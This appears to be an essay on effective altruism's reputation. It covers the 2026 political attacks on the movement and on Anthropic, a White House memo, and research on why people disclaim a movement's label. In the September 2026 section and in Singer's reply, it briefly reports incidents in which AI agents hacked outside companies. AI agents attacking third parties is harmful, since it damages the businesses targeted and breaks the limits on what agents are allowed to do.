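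As evidence that the donations had swayed public opinion, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in too many ways for that gap to measure the effect of donations. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the dangers these billionaires talk about.

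According to Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, Sacks also argues that companies such as Anthropic talk about safety to get rules that will hurt their competitors. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections, were calling the AI safety community "doomers" and accusing it of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. The super PACs' backers included Meta and OpenAI, which compete with Anthropic and so had reason to spread this argument, and technology figures allied with Trump.

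One industry super PAC had picked its first target in November 2025: Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running in a crowded Democratic primary for Congress. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought this was a poor choice because Bores wasn't close to being the frontrunner.

Some of the hostility to "doomers" may have been paid for. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* concludes that more than 80 influencers were probably paid to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". A campaign group critical of AI companies publishes the site, and the conclusion is partly guesswork because most of the posts didn't mention payment. One post was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president,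 Greg Brockman. Even if the site is right about every payment, the influencers' readers may already have disliked AI safety campaigners, just as many Americans may have distrusted AI without Moskovitz's influence.

### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used the label to attack Anthropic in a dispute over a military contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and the company refused to drop all its restrictions. In a statement reproduced in the EA Forum post *Department of War*, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military while "cloaked in the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and described its terms of service as "defective altruism". Common Dreams reported that he ordered his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and said that no military contractor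 could do business with it.

Hegseth was using effective altruism to explain Anthropic's motives. That explanation is possible, given the company's early staff and investors. But a company with no ties to effective altruism could also want limits on military uses of its product, because it doubts the product is reliable enough or because its staff would object.

Not all officials were hostile after that. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, by a writer who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, describes the administration reconsidering its view of AI's dangers because of a new model. Curi and Caputo also note that some officials had put aside their complaints about the company before September.

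### September 2026

The next round began when AI company leaders Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk called for slower AI development after several incidents in which AI agents hacked outside companies. Shares in chip makers fell.

Trump responded on Monday 14 September. In a post quoted in the Altoona Mirror's *Trump calls data center concerns a ‘conspiracy’* (2026), he dismissed "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" as a "HOAX". He blamed a "SICK conspiracy" and said he himself would be a sufficient guardrail, according to The Vindicator's *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ blasts data center opposition* (2026). The same day he told Jensen Huang, the head of chip maker Nvidia, "The robots will not be taking over."

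The Defense Department then named effective altruism as the enemy, posting "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X with a picture of Trump raising his fist. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Scribner (2026) had reported both statements by Tuesday afternoon in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. On Thursday, Gold (2026) described the post in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* as part of a wider effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. That Saturday, Trump promised not to "hinder or stifle" the AI industry's growth.

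Nolan and Forlini explain the attacks as an attempt to discredit worries about AI before Congress could turn them into law. Trump's officials feared falling behind China, and AI shares had been holding up the stock market. The reporters' interpretation fits the timing, but some officials may also have sincerely disliked what they had heard about the movement.

In the week of 21 September, a memo began circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo, who obtained it, report that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work for the White House. The writer placed Dario Amodei at the foundation of effective altruism, also named his sister Daniela, and called their ties to the movement "The Anthropic knot".

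### How accurate was the memo?

The memo's author mixed real connections with exaggerations.

| Claim in the memo | What the record supports |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei helped to build the network | He was an early donor, pledger and adviser, but not a founder |
| Daniela Amodei helped to build it | She gave to GiveWell and was enthusiastic about the movement in 2017; there is little sign that she built anything |
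| The movement "built the AI-doom pipeline" | It paid for much of the field, but the worry is older than the movement |
| It puts foreigners before citizens | It counts them equally |
| It puts shrimp before families | Some members work on shrimp welfare; the main donor stopped funding work on invertebrates in 2024 |
| It puts hypothetical future people before the living | True of some longtermists, but not of donors who buy malaria nets |
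| It puts possible machine minds before Americans | Some members study whether AI could have moral status; the main donor stopped funding this too |

Dario Amodei was an early supporter of effective altruism and later advised its largest funder, but he founded neither Giving What We Can nor GiveWell, and calling him a founder of the movement is inaccurate. The claim about Daniela seems to rest heavily on her marriage to Karnofsky, which connects her to the movement but isn't work she did for it.

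The claim about foreigners is wrong as worded, but it reflects a real disagreement. Someone who thinks a government should put its own citizens first can reasonably object to officials who count everyone equally. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* makes a more personal version of the objection, that your daughter's smile is and should be dearer to you than a stranger's. Effective altruists can answer that people who take the movement's best-known pledge promise a tenth of their income and can spend the rest on their families.

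The memo also listed abortion, veganism and civil rights for digital minds, but didn't tie any of them directly to Dario Amodei. Amodei could want a slowdown without being an effective altruist, since Altman had asked for one despite having called the movement badly flawed. One official told Axios that Amodei was "a little too weird" to meet Trump, and others saw him as an easy target because of his politics.

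### Singer, the left and Trump's own supporters

Peter Singer replied on 20 October in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer 2026). He wrote that donors had sent $1.4 billion through GiveWell to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives, at about $4,100 a life, while the Trump administration had made devastating cuts to foreign aid. He said he was not a doomer, but argued that effective altruists had been right to warn a decade ago that AI might not do what people wanted, and cited the recent hacks by AI agents.

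Singer's reply is strongest on charity. It gives the movement too much credit, since people can donate through GiveWell without being effective altruists, but the lives saved count regardless of who donated. On AI, he partly agrees with the memo. He writes that effective altruists "inspired leaders at AI labs" to call for a slower pace, which is close to the memo's allegation, though he is proud of it. He doesn't mention FTX or the movement's financial ties to Anthropic, which its more careful critics would want him to discuss.

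Critics on the left sided with neither the Trump administration nor the effective altruism movement. In The Nation, Futrelle called the administration's story a conspiracy theory and traced it through Sacks and the right-wing site Breitbart, but he thought the movement's excesses were far worse than its fear of AI. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in The New Republic, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued that the Silicon Valley elite had embraced effective altruism because it justified hoarding wealth.

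The group Humans First was an awkward case for the administration because more than 60 Trump loyalists, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed its letter asking him to examine and approve the most powerful new AI models before release. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that effective altruists had a role in the group's origins, which made some of Trump's allies suspect that it was a front for wealthy donors. Whether it was a front is a fair question, but donor influence is a poor explanation of why Bannon signed unless someone can show that the donors changed his mind. If any campaign for AI safety counts as effective altruism because an effective altruist once helped it, the label no longer separates the movement from people who only agree with it about AI.

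### What the polls can show

Nine days after Trump's "hoax" post, Nolan and Forlini wrote that they thought hostility to AI had grown since the attacks began. They cited a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In those weeks Americans had also heard about AI agents hacking companies and about the heads of the firms that made those agents asking to slow down. Any of these could have worried people, and a single figure doesn't show whether the share had risen. The poll question was also about AI, so it doesn't measure what people thought of effective altruists.

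According to Singer, The Economist called effective altruism "this century's biggest idea" on its October 2026 cover and reported majority support among people who knew what the movement stood for. That doesn't show that the administration's attacks failed. Rethink Priorities had already found in 2025 that 65 to 70% of Americans who knew of the movement felt positive about it, so "majority support" could mean a rise, a fall of more than ten points or no change.

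To test the campaign's effect, pollsters would have to ask a very large sample the same question before and after September. If 1.5% of Americans can explain effective altruism, a survey of 5,000 people would include about 75 who can. With 75 in each survey, the margin of error on the difference is about 15 points, so an apparent fall in support from 67% to 57% could be due to chance.

The attacks also changed who had heard of the movement. Someone who first saw the name in the Pentagon's post would count as aware of it in October but not in August. The average opinion among people aware of it could therefore fall without anyone changing their mind, or rise if many of the newly aware disliked Trump.

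### Did people drop the label or take it up?

There is little sign that the attacks led any prominent person to disclaim the label for the first time. Curi and Caputo write that Anthropic had been working to distance itself from the movement, but both Amodeis had refused the label well before the memo. In September 2026, a Senate aide or a Pentagon contractor had an obvious new reason to keep quiet about any ties to the movement, but there is no record of how many did.

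There is equally little evidence that people who had avoided the label claimed it because officials attacked it. Some effective altruists were delighted by the attention in February. In the EA Forum discussion *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (2026), one wrote that Hegseth's line about "sanctimonious rhetoric" had "made my heart leap with joy!" Singer defended the movement by name in October. But he has been associated with it from the start, and people who post on the EA Forum are hardly new to it.

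Refusing the label did not protect Dario Amodei. He had been telling interviewers for three years that he wasn't an effective altruist, but the memo's author still described him as foundational to the movement.

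## Why people disclaim a movement, and how the cases compare

Denials like Dario Amodei's are common well outside effective altruism. Sociologists and psychologists have studied them among homeless people, football fans, feminists and film actors. Their research can suggest why people disclaim a movement and how to test those explanations, but it can't show why a particular effective altruist gave a particular answer.

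### Stigma and the ways people talk around it

In his 1963 book *Stigma*, the sociologist Erving Goffman defined stigma as an attribute that deeply discredits a person. He worked mainly from memoirs and case histories of people with disabilities, prison records and other stigmas, and ran no experiments. He argued that people whose stigma is obvious have to deal with everyone else's discomfort, while those who can hide it have to control information by deciding whom to tell and when to lie.

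A tie to effective altruism can be hidden or publicly known. A junior engineer can keep quiet about a conference she attended in 2019, because nobody will look it up. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, can't do the same with her wedding website. But she can do what Goffman called *covering*, which means admitting something while keeping it from taking over the conversation. Her later remark that some people overlap with a political ideology without having an affiliation is a fair example.

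David Snow and Leon Anderson studied people with far fewer resources, following and interviewing homeless people in Austin, Texas, for two years in the 1980s and spending more than 500 hours on the streets, according to UCI News' *‘Framing’ the homeless*. *Identity Work among the Homeless* (Snow and Anderson, 1987) describes three ways these people defended their sense of who they were. Some embraced life on the street, some told partly invented stories about themselves, and some distanced themselves from other homeless people, from the roles open to them or from institutions such as shelters. Their responses varied with how long they had been homeless.

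Effective altruists distance themselves from the same three things: other people ("I'm not one of those utilitarians"), a role ("I'm not an effective altruist") and an institution ("the Centre for Effective Altruism doesn't speak for me"). Someone can reject any one of these without rejecting the others. The comparison with homeless people is limited, because talk was one of the few ways they had to protect their self-respect, while an AI executive has plenty of other sources of it.

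People also adjust their ties to groups that carry no lasting stigma. For *Basking in Reflected Glory* (1976), Cialdini, Borden and colleagues had observers count the students wearing their university's name or emblem in psychology classes at seven universities every Monday of the 1973 football season. They scored each Monday as a fraction of that university's highest count. The average was 0.63 after a win and 0.44 after a loss or draw. Six of the seven universities showed the pattern. The exception was Michigan, which won every game but one, a draw that its supporters thought it had deserved to win.

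The researchers then telephoned 173 students, gave them a short quiz with made-up results and asked about a recent match. Students said "we" more often when describing a win than a loss, and the difference was largest among those who had just been told they did badly in the quiz. The researchers concluded that people advertise a connection with winners to repair their own image. *Forty years of BIRGing* (2016) reports a repeat of both studies ("BIRGing" is short for basking in reflected glory). The clothing result held up well, with students more than twice as likely to wear university clothes after wins, but the telephone result did not. People do seem to show off a winning team, but the claim that they do it to repair their image is less secure.

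C. R. Snyder and two colleagues tested the other half of the idea in 1986. They put students into small teams, told some teams that they had failed at a task, and offered everyone a team badge. Students told that their team had failed were less likely to take and wear one. Turning down a badge from a team you just joined is much easier than leaving a movement that includes your friends and your employer, so the experiment is probably better evidence that people feel an impulse to distance themselves from a failed group than of how often they act on it.

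### Opponents, and supporters without the name

Refusing to identify with a group is different from defining yourself against it. Kimberly Elsbach and C. B. Bhattacharya called the second attitude *disidentification*, which combines a feeling of being separate from an organisation with a view of it as a rival or enemy. They studied it in *Defining Who You Are By What You're Not* (2001), using focus groups in Atlanta and a survey about the National Rifle Association (NRA), the American gun-rights lobby.

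INFORMS's *Negative Perception of NRA, Controversial Organizations Helps Many Maintain a Positive Identity* (2001) describes a survey with 405 usable replies. People rejected the NRA because its values clashed with theirs and because they feared others would think they agreed with it. They were also more likely to reject it if they thought all its members felt the same way about gun control, or if they had little personal experience of members. Some said they were likely to boycott companies that supported the NRA or donate to its opponents. A later mail survey found little sign that opponents did much beyond talking about the NRA, though people who identified with it did.

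Few people who call themselves "EA-adjacent" treat effective altruism as an enemy. They are more like the women who say "I'm not a feminist, but...". A psychologist studied these women in a survey published in 2004. Women who graduated from the University of Michigan in the early 1950s, 1972 or 1992 answered three questions about equality, such as whether men and women should get equal pay for the same work. They then chose between a page of questions for feminists and a page for nonfeminists.

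Of the 272 women in the analysis, 45% agreed with all three statements and chose the feminist page. Another 31% agreed with all three but chose the other page or couldn't decide. These women had done no more for women's rights, through actions such as petitions, donations and rallies, than the women who rejected both the name and at least one of the beliefs. The feminists had done more, even after the researcher allowed for education, feminist relatives and experience of sexism. They were also more likely to have grown up with a feminist in the family. The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they complained that feminists were extreme, so disliking the stereotype doesn't seem to be enough to make someone drop the name.

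The survey can't show whether taking the name leads women to act or acting leads them to take the name, and only 30% of the graduates replied. Still, the pattern matches the 2018 EA Survey, in which people who accepted the movement's ideas but not its label were much less likely to have taken the Giving What We Can pledge. The 2019 Leaders Forum doesn't fit this pattern, because many of the most active people in the movement refused the label there.

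The sociologist Chris Bobel's 2007 work fits those leaders better. Bobel interviewed people who campaigned to change attitudes to menstruation, and found that some of them would not call themselves activists. They thought an activist was someone who lived for the cause and never let up, and they fell short of this "perfect standard". Cortese (2015), in *I'm a "good" activist, you're a "bad" activist*, asked 35 members of two LGBTQ organisations what an activist was and whether they were one. Their answers fell into three kinds of activist identity, so even colleagues working on the same issues did not agree on what being an activist required.

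### Guilt by association in Hollywood

In the early 1950s, film studios refused to hire about 300 actors, writers and others suspected of being communists. Elizabeth Pontikes, Giacomo Negro and Hayagreeva Rao studied people who were never on that blacklist but had worked with someone who was. Their chance of finding work fell by 13%, according to Stanford GSB (2010), the business school where Rao taught, even if they had worked with that person before the list existed. For actors who had worked with a blacklisted writer, it fell by 20%. Artists from top-ten films had a larger drop than others, but winning an Oscar gave some protection.

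More recent work makes the size of that effect less certain. Tan and Wang (2024), in *McCarthyism, Media, and Political Repression*, compared accused actors with former co-stars with similar careers. From 1950 to 1954, the accused appeared in about one fewer film or television title a year than the co-stars. If stigma had spread through working together, co-stars who had appeared with an accused actor several times should have suffered more than those who had done so once. Tan and Wang found no sign of this, but fewer than 5% of the co-stars had appeared with the same accused actor more than once, so they could easily have missed a real effect.

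Tan and Wang also found that films with accused actors released around the time of the accusations earned as much as other films, so audiences don't seem to have stayed away. Most of the lost work was in television, where sponsors didn't want to offend anyone. The most likely explanation is that employers feared a public reaction that didn't happen.

One or two Americans in a hundred can explain what effective altruism is, and most of those like it. But a link to the movement could still hurt a job applicant if employers or officials expected other people to object. Actors who confessed to communist ties and named other people saw their careers recover within about a year. Disavowing a movement can therefore work when somebody has the power to accept the disavowal, but no one in Washington was offering Dario Amodei such a deal.

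A stigma can also outlast its cause. *Destigmatization and Its Imbalanced Effects in Labor Markets* reports that as the blacklist lost its force, the former colleagues of blacklisted artists suffered a larger penalty than the artists themselves. It suggests that employers consciously tried to be fair to people on the list but didn't notice their prejudice against those people's colleagues. If effective altruism's reputation recovers, people linked to the movement only through friends could be the last to benefit. Those friendships need not be close, since *The infection of bad company* (2012), an article on stigma by association, describes such stigma as spreading through anything from family ties to a chance appearance in the wrong company.

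### Six explanations

In April 2025, effective altruists argued on their forum about why so many of them had become "EA-adjacent". That argument and the research suggest six explanations.

*Modesty* is the explanation closest to Bobel's. People think an effective altruist gives away more than they do, works harder or accepts all of the movement's ideas, and they don't want to claim to be one.

People may also *fear stigma*. The post that started the forum argument compared this fear to trauma. Its author thought that early members had watched a student club grow into a movement backed by tens of billions of dollars, then lost more than half the money in a few days and concluded that the whole world blamed them. He thought the world had barely noticed. Surveys of public awareness support him about the general public, but the Hollywood evidence suggests that fear of employers could be more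 sensible than he allows.

Some people *feel let down by leaders*. One participant had been telling friends about effective altruism since 2012 and had planned a career around it. This person pulled away before FTX failed, after complaining to prominent members about a popular blogger's politics and getting what seemed a very weak response. Another participant said the complaint rested on factual errors. The first replied, correctly, that a feeling of betrayal can explain why someone leaves even if it is mistaken.

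*Confusion over what the name means* is a problem of communication. The same participant compared it to telling someone who has only met Mormons that you are a Christian. You may be a liberal Episcopalian, but your listener will picture a Mormon. A newcomer said that if he called himself an effective altruist, people would assume that he read a lot of blog posts and worked in technology or finance, when he meant that he cared about how charities spend money.

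Some people may disclaim the movement because of *real disagreement* with it. Many effective altruists doubt that anyone can safely build AI that matches human abilities, and people at Anthropic have chosen to try, so they might reasonably not want to answer for the movement's opinions. Another participant thought confusion was part of this reason too, since the disagreement would matter less if outsiders knew that effective altruists argue about AI among themselves.

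The last explanation is *tactical gain near power*. More people from the movement deal with governments and large investors now than in 2018, and they have more to gain by avoiding an awkward name. A critic objected that avoiding the name only helps because it is unpopular, which would make this another form of fear. That is true of some cases, but people also discount the views of known supporters. If your listener knows you support the New York Yankees, your prediction that they will win counts for less, however popular the team is. An official giving advice on AI might avoid every label for the same reason.

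### What each explanation predicts

These explanations lead to different expectations about when people drop the name, whom they tell, and what they do next.

| Explanation | When people refuse the name | Mainly to whom | Also in private? | Does their work change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modesty | From the start | Anyone, including insiders | Yes | No |
| Fear of stigma | After bad publicity | Reporters, employers, strangers | Much less | They hide links but keep working |
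| Feeling let down | After learning of a failure by leaders | Insiders first | Yes | They leave groups and events |
| Confusion over the name | At any time | People who know little about it | No | No |
| Real disagreement | When their views diverge | Anyone who asks | Yes | Often, and they can say what they reject |
| Tactical gain | On moving close to power | People whose support they need | No | Little |

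What a person says in private would be the most useful evidence of their motive, but it is also the hardest to get. People who disclaim the movement out of fear or for tactical reasons would probably answer differently in private, while those who do so out of modesty or disagreement would not. The timing of a disclaimer is easier to check but is weaker evidence. Someone who stopped using the label in December 2022 may have been frightened, or may have just learned how the movement's leaders had treated the warnings about Sam Bankman-Fried.

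The results of surveys taken after FTX collapsed are better explained by fear of stigma than by real disagreement. A year after the collapse, respondents who had stopped saying "EA" but still promoted its projects or ideas outnumbered those who had stopped working on its projects by nearly eight to one. That ratio is probably too high, because people who had given up on the movement were less likely to respond. Some of those who dropped the name may also have lost trust in the movement's leaders, since a similar share of respondents had reported a substantial loss of trust in them just after the collapse. Nobody has published how much the two groups overlap.

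In the first of those surveys, from December 2022, respondents who put the long-term future first were less likely than supporters of global poverty work to say that they would associate with the movement less in public. This counts slightly against tactical gain as the main motive, since the first group should have been the keenest to hide their links if people were mainly protecting their influence over AI. But most respondents had no such influence to protect, and the survey took place a year before the fight over OpenAI's board.

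hbesceli, who used to work at the Centre for Effective Altruism, offers some evidence for disappointment. Of the long-standing effective altruists hbesceli knows, none belongs to a local group and only a handful are active on the forum. People who were only hiding from journalists could still have gone to a private meeting. Then again, they could simply be older and busier, or have found all the contacts they need at work.

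### The cases side by side

FTX cannot be the only reason that people disclaim effective altruism, because somewhere between 30% and half of the participants at the 2019 Leaders Forum refused the label three years before the company failed. They did so at a private meeting of people who knew the movement well, and many went on working for it. Modesty would explain this, but it is hard to explain by fear or tactics. Confusion is also a poor explanation, because everyone there knew what the name meant.

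The 2019 meeting doesn't show that FTX was unimportant, though. People who refused the name before FTX collapsed may have had quite different reasons from those who dropped it afterwards.

In the table, an explanation "fits" if it is consistent with what is on record about timing, audience and behaviour. This is a weak test, and several explanations often pass it.

| Case | Kinds of tie | Who disclaimed | When | To whom | What fits |
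|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute (MIRI) | Belief, taking part, money | Nobody prominent; staff were happy with the link in 2019 | – | – | Nothing to explain |
| DeepMind's founders | Narrow belief, money, personal | Nobody; they never took the label | – | – | Nothing to explain |
| Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving) | All four | Its chief executive said the label had "baggage" | 2026 | A reporter | Tactical gain, fear of stigma |
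| Helen Toner, later on OpenAI's board | Taking part, money | Toner, who objected to the noun | 2014 | Other effective altruists | Modesty, confusion |
| Leaders Forum | Taking part, often money and belief | 30% to half of participants | 2019 | Each other | Modesty |
| Ordinary members after FTX | Taking part, belief | 31% of those surveyed stopped using the name | 2022–23 | The public | Fear of stigma, feeling let down |
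| Dario Amodei | All four | Amodei | 2023–26 | Interviewers | Disagreement, fear of stigma, tactical gain |
| Daniela Amodei | Belief, money, personal | Amodei | 2025 | Wired | Fear of stigma, tactical gain |
| Washington fellows and think tanks | Mostly money | No prominent person for the first time | – | – | Too little evidence |

The strength of people's ties to effective altruism doesn't by itself predict whether they disclaim it. DeepMind's founders had few links to the movement and no label to refuse, while MIRI had many and didn't mind the label. The label became a problem mainly for people with strong ties who needed the goodwill of outsiders, such as investors, new donors or officials. This is consistent with people disclaiming the label for tactical gain or from fear of stigma, but reporters also tend to ask these same people about it. An effective altruist who runs a malaria charity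 may feel just as uneasy about the label and never have to say so in print.

Coefficient Giving is the clearest example of an organisation whose words differed from its behaviour, because it gave the effective altruism movement more money while saying less about it. An organisation that had lost faith in the movement would be unlikely to do that. Its chief executive also spoke openly about the reputational problem, so the organisation concealed little when it distanced itself from the name.

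Dario Amodei's motive is harder to identify. He refused the label in July 2023, eight months after FTX failed, which suggests fear, but nobody has published an earlier interview in which he accepted it. His partial sympathy for effective altruism also suggests some disagreement. A list of what he rejects, or a colleague's account of him rejecting the label in private before 2022, would be good evidence of real disagreement.

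Modesty doesn't explain his sister's answers to Wired well. A modest person might say that she doesn't do enough to deserve the name, but she wouldn't call it outdated. Confusion doesn't explain them well either, because someone worried about a misunderstanding would normally try to clear it up. Her later comparison with politics did more to clear it up. If forum readers are right that ridicule changed her answer, then she had come to fear looking evasive more than she feared the label.

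### What happens to a name that people leave

Refusing the label may be sensible for each person and still do damage when many people do it. Suppose that 105 people use a name in public and five of them have disgraced themselves. An outsider who meets one of the 105 at random has a 4.8% chance of meeting one of the five. That chance hardly changes if one respectable person stops using the name, but it rises to 20% if 80 do.

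Later departures do more harm than early ones. The eightieth person to leave raises the figure by about 0.8 percentage points, roughly seventeen times as much as the first, and by then the name looks bad enough to give the remaining twenty a strong reason to leave too. These numbers are invented. Real publicity gives a worse impression than a random meeting would, because newspapers write about Bankman-Fried far more often than about a civil servant who donates a tenth of her salary.

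This is the best argument for William MacAskill's 2025 proposal of a "civic duty" to keep using the name. The proposal's weakness is that individuals would take the risk while others got most of the benefit. A junior researcher who loses a job offer over the label suffers the whole loss herself, and her use of the label barely improves its reputation. The duty would fall more reasonably on people with secure positions, who risk less and whom the public is more likely to notice, but they are the people who have most often distanced themselves from the label.

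In the research on the NRA, people with little experience of its members were more likely to reject it. If that also holds for effective altruism, likeable people who hide their connection to it may also harm the movement, by leaving their colleagues with only the stereotype. The Michigan survey is consistent with this, since women who called themselves feminists were more likely to mention knowing a feminist. But both results are correlations, and people who already like a movement may seek out its members.

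Evasive answers also make true ones less believable. If people with strong ties and people with none both say "I'm not really involved", a listener learns nothing from it. Claims like Shultz's about hidden effective altruists at Anthropic then become harder to dismiss, and the evasion may harm a colleague who has never had anything to do with the movement.

Outsiders who can't rely on what people say will look at their connections instead. The White House memo, for example, cited Daniela Amodei's ties as evidence that she had helped to build the movement. More candour from the people it was about wouldn't have stopped a hostile adviser from writing the memo, but it might have given other readers an accurate first-hand account to compare with it.

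### The right to refuse it

None of this obliges anyone to call themselves an effective altruist. The blacklist shows the harm powerful people can do when they insist on sorting everyone by affiliation. Congress's investigators pressed witnesses about their politics and demanded the names of others, and even a truthful answer could end a career. A Senate aide who keeps quiet about having once attended an effective altruism conference, while officials are attacking the movement by name, is protecting herself from a similar but much milder threat.

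People's views also change. One participant in the forum debate had identified as an effective altruist for several years but now felt "post-EA", having kept some of the ideas and discarded others. It would be strange to expect this person to mention the movement in every conversation about charity.

People are free to choose their own labels, but that doesn't let them decide what a word means for everyone else. Some people seem to privately define effective altruists as ruthless utilitarians who never doubt themselves, and then deny being one. A reporter who asks about effective altruism probably means something simpler, such as the people who go to the conferences and write on the forum. An answer based on a private definition misleads her unless the speaker explains it. "I've given to GiveWell's charities for years, but I don't accept utilitarianism" would take no longer to say and would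 be true under either definition.

How much people should disclose unprompted about their ties to effective altruism depends on what they do. A private donor doesn't have to call herself an effective altruist or explain her beliefs to strangers. An official who writes AI policy while a foundation pays her salary doesn't have to adopt the label either, but she should disclose the payment even if no one asks, because the public needs to know about it to judge her advice.

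For some people, "EA-adjacent" is accurate. One reader who joined the 2025 debate had first heard of effective altruism through the FTX scandal. He had since taken an introductory course, started giving 5% of his income to effective charities and met a few effective altruists. But he had serious doubts about utilitarianism, had never been to a conference and had no plans to change his career. He could use the phrase honestly, but a listener who had heard it from people who used to run the movement's organisations might not believe him.
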